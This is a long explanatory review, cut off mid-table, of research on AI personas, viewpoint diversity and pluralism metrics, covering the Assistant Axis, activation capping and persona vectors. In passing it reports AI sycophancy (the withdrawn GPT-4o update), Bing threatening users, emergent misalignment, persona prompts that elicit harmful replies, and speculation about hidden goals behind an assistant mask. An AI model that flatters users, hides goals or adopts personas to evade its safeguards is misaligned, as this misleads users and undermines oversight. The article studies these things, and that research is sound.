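# Do personas narrow the viewpoints a language model can represent, and do they damage its reasoning?

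## Personas, viewpoints and how their range is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, nearly always in some character. ChatGPT and Claude usually answer questions in the character of a polite, well-informed assistant. If the same model is told to answer as a retired farmer, its vocabulary, tone and often its opinions change. Researchers call such a character a persona. Personas make models pleasant to use, and social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents, but they have raised two worries. The first is that a persona narrows the viewpoints a model can represent, so that a model trained on the writing of millions of people expresses only one person's opinions. The second is that playing a character makes the model reason worse.

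Researchers must define "persona" and "range of viewpoints" before they can settle either question, and studies define both terms differently.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different replies.

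Developers begin by training the network on an enormous collection of documents, with next-token prediction as the only task. The result is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has no settled character, which is why Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken it to an author who can write many people. Post-training is the later work that turns a base model into an assistant, and three methods come up again and again:

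- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with target answers. Training adjusts the network until those answers become more probable.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's preferences between responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
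- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal but adjusts the language model on the preference data directly, with no separate reward model.

All three make some responses more likely and others less likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this narrowing is intended, since developers want good behaviour to be reliable. The worry is that legitimate viewpoints disappear along with abuse and nonsense.

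### Three ways to give a model a persona

The simplest way to give a model a persona is a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model whom to answer as. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested prompts that ranged from a one-sentence occupation ("You are an elementary school teacher"), through successive layers of demographic facts, to a life story of about 150 words. A persona prompt does not change the model's weights. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, ranks prompting as the weakest form of control in his lecture notes, *An Introduction to Character Training*, and writes that it goes surprisingly far but is not stable.

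Persona tuning, also called character training, changes the network. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a recipe for it. They write about ten first-person statements of character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A teacher model answers a set of prompts in that character while the model in training answers the same prompts plainly, and DPO moves the second model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The model then writes about itself and converses with itself in the new character, and supervised fine-tuning on those texts fills in the details. After that the character appears with no instruction in the prompt. (Researchers can also shift a persona by adding a vector to the network's internal activations while it computes a reply. That is activation steering, and it involves no training.)

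The assistant persona is the character a model plays by default, when users haven't asked for another. Post-training teaches a base model to play this part, a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a persona like any other, with a location among the hundreds of roles a model can play.

Someone who tells ChatGPT to answer as a farmer adds a persona prompt to the existing assistant persona, and the reply may show traces of both. So the "no persona" condition in a prompt experiment is rarely free of persona. In Yao's experiment, that condition is the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Such an experiment can show how adding another persona affects an assistant, but to learn what the assistant persona itself changed, researchers have to test the base model or repeat some of the training under controlled conditions.

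### Four meanings of "range of viewpoints"

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets as an illustration, and gives three defensible answers: expand broadly (A), expand with exemptions (B), or keep current access (C). A researcher can measure at least four things to find out how wide a range of viewpoints a model offers on this question.

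Researchers can count the positions in a single reply, or ask the model the same question a hundred times and tally the answers. If the prompt names no perspective and almost all the answers still take the same one, Dierking and colleagues call it default collapse. Researchers can also write twenty persona prompts (a shopkeeper, a courier, a wheelchair user and so on) and see how much the answers vary. Persona collapse, the subject of *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), occurs when simulated people with different profiles lose their differences. Telling the model to adopt a particular position tests its steerability, the ability to take up a specified perspective faithfully on request.

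The results need not agree. Here are two invented models:

| Measurement | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in one open-ended reply | A, B and C, each with reasons | One position only |
| 100 runs, one choice per run | B every time | A 50, B 30, C 20 |
| Pool of 20 personas, one choice each | B from all 20 | A 10, B 6, C 4 |
| Instruction to argue for C | A faithful case for C | A case for C that ends by recommending A |

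Model X would show a broad range of viewpoints if measured by its essays, and about as narrow a range as a model can have if measured by a multiple-choice survey. Both measurements would be correct. The results in the third and fourth rows can differ because an instruction to argue for C gives the model the view, whereas a courier's profile requires it to work out what a courier might think. A model can be good at the first task and very bad at the second.

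Steerability can fail in two ways, which Dierking and colleagues label "can't" and "won't". To tell them apart, they show the model two answers and ask which one expresses the requested perspective. A model that picks the right answer but doesn't produce it when instructed to has a "won't" problem. A model that can't pick the right answer has a "can't" problem, because it has lost the more basic ability to recognize the perspective.

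### Describing, arguing and endorsing

A model describes a view when it reports that people hold it and why. It argues for a view when, on request, it writes the case an advocate would make, without implying that the case is sound. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls such statements "performative assertions", which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, explains as playing devil's advocate or another character. A model endorses a view when it asserts it in its default voice as the answer to the question. This definition leaves open whether a program can believe anything. For measurement, endorsement is the view a model states when someone asks for a straight answer and assigns no role.

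Survey questions mostly measure endorsement, and requests for persuasive essays measure advocacy. OpenAI has separate rules for the two in its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. The outline in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes one rule about assuming an objective point of view and another about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim of the objectivity rule as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". A model that follows both rules will endorse little on contested questions but will argue for almost any position when asked. Its narrow range of endorsements would then be a result of policy, not evidence that it had lost the ability to represent other viewpoints.

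Similarly, a model can describe how opinion is divided without reproducing that division in its answers. For example, it might correctly report that 50% of a city's residents favour A, 30% B and 20% C, but answer A in all of 100 runs when told to answer as a randomly chosen resident. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is about this problem.

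### Three kinds of pluralism

A wide range of answers is not obviously good in itself, because a model that chose among A, B and C at random would give varied answers without representing anyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines three standards that relate the range to something outside the model, and most later work uses the paper's names for them.

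Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The window *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its response includes every answer in that set and no unreasonable ones. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

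Steerable pluralism requires a model's response to a question to reflect a given attribute faithfully. The attribute may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the condition is to give priority to people with limited mobility, and the reply must explain and follow that priority coherently. A change in the reply is not enough, because the new reply may be a caricature. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this risk when the attribute is as broad as a whole demographic group.

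Distributional pluralism asks for matching frequencies. For each answer *y*, the model should be about as likely to give it as the reference population is:

*P*(model gives *y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(population gives *y* | *x*)

One standard is that a model's answers over many runs should match the distribution of opinion in a population. If residents divide 50/30/20 on car-free streets, the answers should too, and if nearly all residents agree, so should nearly all the answers. This is the natural standard for simulating a survey, but a poor one for a system whose behaviour needs tight control, and it would reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also requires choosing a population, which is hard for a general assistant with users everywhere.

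The choice of population matters because a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but still produces the correct overall split of 50/50.

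Overton pluralism is measured mainly by counting the positions in one reply, distributional pluralism by sampling replies repeatedly, and steerable pluralism by testing steerability. A pool of personas can serve any of these three kinds of pluralism, so it has no standard of its own. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) generate several personas for a medical dilemma. Depending on the goal, they then merge the personas' statements into one reply, select the most relevant persona, or combine the personas' probability distributions.

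### Counting positions

Suppose a researcher has the tally from a hundred runs and wants one number for its breadth. The plain count of positions will not do, since a 99/1 split and a 50/50 split both contain two. A better measure is the effective number of positions, which starts from the entropy of the shares. If position *i* has share *pᵢ*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*  and  effective number = exp(*H*)

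If *K* positions are equally common, the effective number is *K*. A 50/50 split therefore gives exactly 2, with *H* equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. With a 90/10 split, *H* falls to about 0.33 and the effective number to about 1.4. The second position adds only about 0.4 to the effective number, whereas an equally common one would add 1. Model Y's 50/30/20 split gives about 2.8, and Model X's hundred identical choices give 1.

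Ecologists devised the measure, which they call Hill-Shannon diversity, to compare the diversity of species. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) prefer it to a raw count, which leaves out the shares, and to raw entropy, whose logarithmic scale makes comparisons hard to interpret. On the Hill-Shannon scale, an effective number of 4 means twice as much diversity as an effective number of 2.

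Measuring the range of viewpoints in free text requires first deciding what counts as one position. Yao has a language model extract each opinion as a self-contained sentence, converts the sentences into vectors, and groups those that are close together. Yao also reports the Vendi score, which is related to the effective number but uses degrees of similarity, so it doesn't require separate groups. Wright and colleagues group claims that logically imply one another. Finer grouping gives a larger number, so figures from different studies are seldom comparable. Sample size also affects the number because rare positions appear only in large samples, so both studies trim their samples to a common size or completeness before comparing them.

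The effective number also does not reflect which answers a model favours. A model that chooses A over C by nine to one scores 1.4, as does a model with the opposite preference. The effective number also does not show whether any valid answers are missing. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage for that purpose, as the share of all valid answers that appears among a system's answers. If the valid answers are A, B and C, a model that splits its choices evenly between A and B has an effective number of 2 and a coverage of two thirds. Calculating coverage requires a list of the valid answers, which again raises the problem of drawing the window.

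### Faults of reasoning

The second worry, that personas damage reasoning, needs its own measurements because a model may reason well or badly however many opinions it expresses. This worry covers four faults in reasoning.

- Needless refusal: the model declines a request that is harmless. Asked to write the case for keeping cars on a high street, it replies that it cannot take sides.
- Extra errors: the model gives more wrong answers under a persona than without it, on questions that have known answers.
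- Motivated reasoning: the model judges evidence by whether it suits an identity or a wished-for conclusion. Given the persona of a keen cyclist, it might rate a flawed traffic study as sound when the study favours car-free streets and object to the same flaw when the study does not.
- Sycophancy: the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because, as Lambert recounts, it flattered users and cheered on bad ideas.

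Some apparent errors are part of playing a persona accurately. A model told to play a medieval physician should get the circulation of the blood wrong, and the error counts against it only if the user also asked for the truth. Sycophancy can likewise be mistaken for steerability. A model that gives a one-sided argument is following instructions if the user said "argue my side", but it is being sycophantic if the user asked "is my plan any good?"

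## How an assistant persona differs from pretrained text prediction

The worry that personas narrow a model's viewpoints rests on the theory that a base model can produce the text of many different writers, and that post-training makes one character the usual speaker. Documents seldom describe their authors, but what comes next depends heavily on who is writing. A shopkeeper who fears losing customers and a parent who cycles to school would continue "The council wants to close our street to cars, and" differently. A network that uses clues about the writer will predict text better than one that ignores them, so training on next-token prediction encourages the network to use those clues.

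### Simulators and their characters

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, supplied much of the vocabulary for this distinction. GPT models did not seem to pursue any one goal across all their texts, although the right prompt could make them pursue one. The essay therefore distinguishes the simulator (the model) from the simulacra (the people and things that appear in its text). Goals belong to the simulacra, and by the same reasoning so do opinions. If a base model writes a plea for car-free streets, the opinion belongs to the simulated writer, and the next run may simulate someone who opposes them.

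*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers the simplest kind of chatbot, a base model with a hidden script in front of the conversation. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges, and the model continues it. The paper calls this role play, but adds that the model never settles on one character, unlike an actor who learns a part in advance. At any point the text so far fits many characters, and each further line rules some of them out.

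Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't pick any and only keeps its answers consistent with each other. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

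Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no authentic voice of its own. In February 2023, users got the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine to threaten them and declare its love. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the users had steered the conversation towards other characters, many of which appear in the novels and film scripts in the training data, rather than exposed a hidden personality. Likewise, a base model has a distribution of opinions on car-free streets across the writers it can simulate, rather than an opinion of its own.

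### The mixture and its entropy

A formula makes the theory precise. Let *x* be the text so far, *y* a possible continuation and *c* a character. Then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

with the sum taken over all characters. The first factor is the probability that *c* is the one writing, given the text so far. The second is the probability that *c* would continue with *y*. The model's output is thus a mixture of what different characters would write, weighted by how well each fits the context.

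Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use a continuous version, in which a hidden state stands for the writer's emotions, beliefs and goals. They also explain why a base model should approximate the human mixture. Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p* over the real continuations in the collection, and that average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the collection. With enough text from a representative set of people, the model's writers would vary as the real ones do. (In their tests, base models gave human replies about the same probability as their own, which post-trained models did not.)

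Answers drawn from the mixture vary for two reasons: the characters disagree with one another, and each character is also somewhat unpredictable. Fixing the character removes the first kind of variation. In terms of entropy,

*H*(*Y* | *x*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*, *x*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *x*)

The left side is the entropy of the mixture. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual characters, weighted by *p*(*c* | *x*). The second is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the character reduces uncertainty about the answer. Mutual information is never negative, so on average a single character's answers have no more entropy than the mixture's. The two are equal only when every character gives the same answers at the same rates.

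Suppose that half of the writers who fit a context say yes to a proposal 90% of the time, and the other half say yes 10% of the time. The mixture says yes 50% of the time, which gives 1 bit of entropy. (Bits come from logarithms to base 2, not the natural logarithms used earlier.) Either group alone has

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so fixing the group cuts the effective number of positions from 2 to about 1.4. A researcher who takes equal samples from the two groups and pools them gets the 50/50 split back, and with it the full bit.

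A narrow range of answers from one persona therefore doesn't show that the model has lost any viewpoints, since pooling personas may restore the range. But pooling works only if the model keeps a different answer rate for each group. In the simplest form of persona collapse, the model answers yes 90% of the time under both labels, so the pooled answers have 0.47 bits of entropy, the same as one group's.

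The inequality holds on average, so a particular character can still have more entropy than the mixture. If 90% of writers answer yes 99% of the time, and the other 10% are undecided and answer yes half the time, the mixture is about 94% yes and has 0.32 bits of entropy. An undecided writer has 1 bit, so a persona prompt that selects one roughly triples the entropy.

The inequality also compares a character only with the mixture that contains it, so it doesn't apply to a persona prompt added to the assistant persona. If the assistant answers yes in 99 of 100 runs, almost any faithful persona will widen the range of answers.

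### Assumptions behind the argument

The mixture formula is an identity of probability theory, so it would hold even if nothing in the network resembled a character. It also holds if one divides the possible continuations by the writer's age, the weather or anything else. The claim that something like a character governs the network's predictions is a separate, empirical one. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters explicitly, and their vocabulary doesn't depend on the answer.

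Some text also has no single author. A reader commenting on *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how AI could cause large-scale suffering, gives two examples. Chat logs without usernames make many people look like one, and machine translations imply a different author from the original. A model trained on such text may simulate writers who do not correspond to any real person.

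The weights *p*(*c* | *x*) are also a problem because they reflect how much text each kind of person has contributed, so prolific posters count for more than people who never write online. A base model's mixture can therefore be broad and still be a poor sample of any population. Kang and colleagues state that their result assumes the collection is representative.

The biggest gap is between the entropy of text and the range of viewpoints. Since *y* is text, its entropy includes variation in vocabulary, spelling and tone. Post-training could remove a lot of entropy by making every answer polite and well punctuated, without removing any opinions. It can also remove opinions without removing much entropy.

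One character can describe many views. For example, a reference librarian might answer every question about car-free streets by setting out the cases for positions A, B and C. Her replies hardly vary, so their entropy is close to zero, yet each contains all three positions. A base model that continues the same question as a forum thread might give only A in one run and only C in the next. Moving from the base model to the librarian would reduce the variation between replies but increase the number of positions in each. Whether an assistant persona narrows the range of views therefore depends on the character.

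### What post-training does to the mixture

Marks and colleagues call their version of the theory the persona selection model. They claim that pretraining enables a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users mainly interact. In the mixture formula, the Assistant's weight would approach 1 whenever the text is formatted as a chat. Kang and colleagues describe a similar change. A base model adapts the writer's personality to the context, while in a post-trained model the personality hardly depends on it.

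Training could do this by changing the weights *p*(*c* | *x*), what each character would write, or both. For the viewpoints a model can represent, it matters a good deal which of these training changes.

If post-training changes only the weights on the characters, the other characters remain in the model and a prompt can recover them. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training leaves a Marxist economist with a weight of 1 in 10,000, and that the instruction "answer as a Marxist economist" is 100,000 times as likely to appear before that economist's text as before anyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then about ten to one that the model will answer as the economist. Such a model would show nearly complete default collapse, but its steerability would be almost unchanged. If training instead changes *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the economist still appears on request but recommends what the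 assistant would have recommended. A prompt that only selects the character cannot then recover the original economist.

Marks and colleagues call the strict form of the first possibility the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. On this view, each training example is evidence about who is speaking, so training shifts weight toward characters who would have written it and away from those who would not.

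The best evidence for this comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit produces many kinds of bad behaviour. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also expressed a desire to harm humans. The persona selection model's explanation is that training makes the model act like the sort of person who would slip security holes into a stranger's program. The wider misalignment does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same, but an obliging programmer would also write it if asked. That difference is hard to explain without referring to character.

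The same mechanism could unintentionally narrow viewpoints. The Center on Long-Term Risk loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities, which occur together in a model because they occur together in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. By analogy, training a model to sound patient, educated and tactful might also lead it to express the opinions common among people who write that way. Neither source tests this on political or moral opinions, so the effect on viewpoints remains a hypothesis.

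Other evidence also counts against pure reweighting. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to request a probability exercise (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The text stopped during the user's turn, just before the result. A model that only predicted what people write would make the two outcomes about equally likely. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 variants, while the base model underneath Claude typically stayed near 50%.

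The assistant's preferences had thus affected words attributed to someone else. Marks and colleagues offer "persona leakage" as one explanation. Post-training, on this account, strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps in every character it plays. If opinions leak in the same way, simulated people will shift towards the assistant's views, and combining many of them will not restore the original mix of views.

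It is unclear how much assistant training affects the model's text prediction outside the assistant role. Without the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which under 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model, and these often related to refusal or to questions about the model's emotions. Post-training may therefore mostly change how likely the model is to produce each character, with some changes to the characters themselves.

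### Rival accounts of the assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They discuss several alternatives, which differ mainly on where any pursuit of goals comes from.

- The "shoggoth" view takes its name from a fictional monster. The network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, and all the goals are theirs.
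- The "router" view lies between these. Post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character should speak, and the choice can serve an end that no character has, such as keeping users engaged.
- An "actor" may stand between network and Assistant: a second human-like character who plays the part and might distort it.
- The "narrative" view places the Assistant in a story whose plot affects how the character behaves, for instance a story in which a helpful machine becomes corrupt.

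The router, which selects the character that responds, matters most for viewpoints. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a liar, or it could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. A model might likewise present one set of opinions to one kind of user and a different set to another, with each character consistent. A tally of its answers across many users would then show a broad range of views, even though each user saw only one set.

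Some critics think the simulator account is out of date. A commenter under Center on Long-Term Risk's post argues that heavy reinforcement learning on tasks where a model receives the results of its own actions pushes it away from pure simulation and makes it more like a person, who can imitate anyone but has one central self. The essay *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a slower feedback loop. A chatbot explains a formula well, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on them. If so, recent base models have learned partly from earlier assistants as well as from people.

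### The Assistant Axis

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network represents characters, so researchers have examined its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a token. They can treat a layer's activations for one token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If two kinds of text produce consistently different activations, subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in that space.

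Lu and colleagues used this method to find the direction that separates the assistant persona from other characters. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which made 1,200 responses per role. The questions invited differences of character, for example by asking about people who take credit for others' work.
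3. A second model judged whether each response really adopted the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role.
5. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, with no role or with a neutral prompt such as "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is the average vector for the default assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. A separate principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, suggests that the axis isn't an artefact of this subtraction. In all three models, the first component ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant lay close to one end of that component and nearer the middle of the others.

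Across the three models, the roles most similar to the default persona included generalist, interpreter and synthesizer, and Qwen's list also had facilitator and moderator. Fool, zealot and narcissist were among the least similar in two of the models. Facilitators and moderators handle other people's opinions, which is consistent with a character who describes many views and endorses few, but a list of role names is weak evidence for this.

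Lu and colleagues also found that steering the models' activations along the axis changed their behaviour. When they gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Chinese company that developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to misuse. Without steering, 1,100 prompts that assign a character likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering reduced this rate significantly, though the models seldom refused outright. When steered, Llama in the role of an eco-extremist suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators, where it had previously suggested sabotage. In the role of an author who wants women subjugated, it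 proposed education and training programmes for women.

A developer will count both replies as successes, but the second replaces the assigned viewpoint with the assistant's own under the same label. The experiment shows that pushing a model towards the assistant persona can make it harder to steer towards hateful and violent views. It does not test whether the same push would also suppress a legitimate minority opinion.

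The axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues used the axis from post-trained models to steer two base models while they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the base models described therapists and consultants more often and a spiritual or religious purpose less often. This fits the claim that the Assistant grew out of helpful human characters already present in the base model. The drop in religious completions also suggests that moving towards the assistant end may narrow the range of speakers a model represents.

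### Holding a model to its persona

Post-trained models do not always stay at the assistant end of the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that coding and writing tasks kept models there, while conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved them away. The latest user message largely determined a model's position. Distance from the assistant end in one turn correlated loosely with the rate of harmful replies in the next, with a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance does not always mean danger, since an angel persona is about as far from the assistant as a demon persona but much less dangerous.

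To limit the drift, the researchers devised activation capping. If *h* is the activation vector, *v* the axis and *τ* a chosen minimum, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the assistant. If it is below *τ*, the rule adds just enough of *v* to raise it to *τ*. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the assistant's typical value and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

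Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall meaningfully on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the cap based on results from these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works. None of the models was a frontier system or used extended reasoning.

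The result is relevant to whether personas damage reasoning, because it shows that a model can be held more firmly to its assistant persona without an obvious loss of ability. But it only compares models held tightly and loosely to that persona, so it cannot show whether acquiring the persona in the first place made the model better or worse at reasoning.

### When trait directions appear

If post-training mainly selects characters, the directions in activation space that represent their traits should exist beforehand. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these directions, called persona vectors, in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved during pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

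A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it descriptions of a man called Alex and a situation to continue. In one version Alex intends harm and finds a neighbour's wallet, and in the other he is harmless. A second model kept only the continuations that were coherent and showed the intended character. The persona vector is the average activation for one version minus the average for the other. They tested the vector by adding it to the model's activations on new, neutral prompts and scoring how strongly the trait appeared.

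Usable vectors emerged within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. Some traits emerged later, and humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early stages also worked on the finished assistant, after all its post-training. In Apertus-8B, a second open model, vectors were present at the earliest stage available, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but most of its vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

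The directions changed over time. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The traits stayed recognisable, but their meaning shifted. For example, sadism became more common in the texts that expressed evil.

Post-training weakened the vectors' effects without erasing them. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the impolite vector. DPO reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and the final round of reinforcement learning had little additional effect. This pattern is consistent with the view that post-training strengthens or weakens existing traits. However, four traits are a small sample, and rudeness and humor are manners of speaking that people of any political opinion may have.

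### One direction under different personas

A direction in a model's activations may also represent different things depending on which persona is speaking. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and turned the choices into a preference score for each task. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the scores. The probe's weights define a preference direction.

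Next they paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless rewrites on the same topics. The probe scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than the rewrites under the assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under an evil persona prompt. The sign of this difference did not change for a comparison probe built on a separate model that encodes only the text's content. The direction therefore seems to track what the current character would choose.

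The sharing between personas is partial. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so the assistant's preferences barely help predict them. The probe trained on the assistant did better, but its predictions still correlated only weakly with the evil persona's preferences (+0.24). A researcher who calibrates such a probe on the assistant and then reads it while the model plays another character could easily mistake that character's preferences for the assistant's.

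### Directions and the range of opinion

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied personas closer to opinions on contested questions than evil, humour or preferences between tasks are. They fed three post-trained models statements typical of 14 personas, including conservatives, liberals, utilitarians and moral nihilists. The personas' activations differed most in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the ethical personas shared many of their characteristic activations, while the political personas had more unique ones.

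That assistant could therefore still tell political positions apart internally, which it would need to do to recognise a perspective. But the models only read these statements, which another language model had written. The experiment does not show that they would express the same views in their own answers, or express them well.

A more basic difficulty is that role vectors, persona vectors and the Assistant Axis all come from averages, which don't record how widely the answers were spread. Suppose that "yes" answers have a value of +1 along some direction, "no" answers −1 and "it depends" 0. A model that says yes half the time and no half the time has an average of 0, and so does a model that always says "it depends", even though the first model's answers have 1 bit of entropy and the second's have none.

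A model may be able to produce views under steering that it never offers otherwise, so steering results don't fill the gap. Kang and colleagues cite the Assistant Axis as the place where a post-trained model's diversity collapses, but that is their interpretation, since Lu and colleagues measured identity, harm and ability, not opinions. A direct test would be to ask a contested question a hundred times with the cap on and a hundred times with it off, and compare the effective number of positions.

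## Experiments that add a persona to the prompt

The simplest way to test whether a persona changes a model's range of opinions is to add one to the prompt. Researchers ask an assistant contested questions in its default character and again in other characters, then compare the opinions it expresses. They don't need access to the model's activations, so the method also works on commercial assistants.

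People who build simulated focus groups often lengthen the character descriptions and make the conversations more elaborate at the same time, so if the opinions become more varied, they can't tell which change was responsible. In *More Is Not More*, Yao varied the two separately.

### Twenty people at five levels of detail

Yao chose 100 questions that allow several reasonable answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Seven models answered the questions in March and April 2026: DeepSeek, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

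Each model answered as a helpful assistant and as 20 invented people, whom Yao described at four levels of detail. For example, the first level describes one person only as an elementary school teacher. The second adds that she is Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. The third adds her degree, household income, marriage, Baptist faith and moderate Democratic politics. The fourth adds a life story, including eleven years of teaching and a tutoring business on the side.

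The models answered in three formats:

- Single replies: each persona answers each question once, which gives 20 replies per question. For comparison, the default assistant answers each question 20 times.
- Interviews: each persona answers, then twice receives the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?"
- Group discussions: five of the personas answer separately, then respond to one another for two more rounds.

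The language model that extracted the opinions discarded plain facts, practical advice and empty hedges such as "There are many perspectives". Yao checked 398 of the extracted statements by hand and accepted 98.2% of them. With a different extraction model, the conditions ranked in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.986).

The main measure of spread is the average distance between opinions. If *xᵢ* is the vector for opinion *i*, the measure is

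*D* = the mean of 1 − cos(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) over all pairs of opinions

Two opinions with the same meaning have a distance near 0, and unrelated ones have a distance near 1. Unlike a count of distinct opinions, *D* does not grow just because a model writes more.

An "opinion" here is often a reason rather than a position. "Shops would lose customers" and "deliveries would become harder" would count as two opinions about car-free streets, although both are reasons to keep the streets open to cars. Some questions fix the position in advance, such as a request for reasons why capitalism is inefficient and harmful. The results therefore describe the range of points in a model's answers, which can widen while the positions stay the same.

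### Most of the gain comes from an occupation

The table gives *D* for the single replies.

| Model | Default | Occupation | + name, age, race, gender, place | + income, religion, politics etc. | + life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
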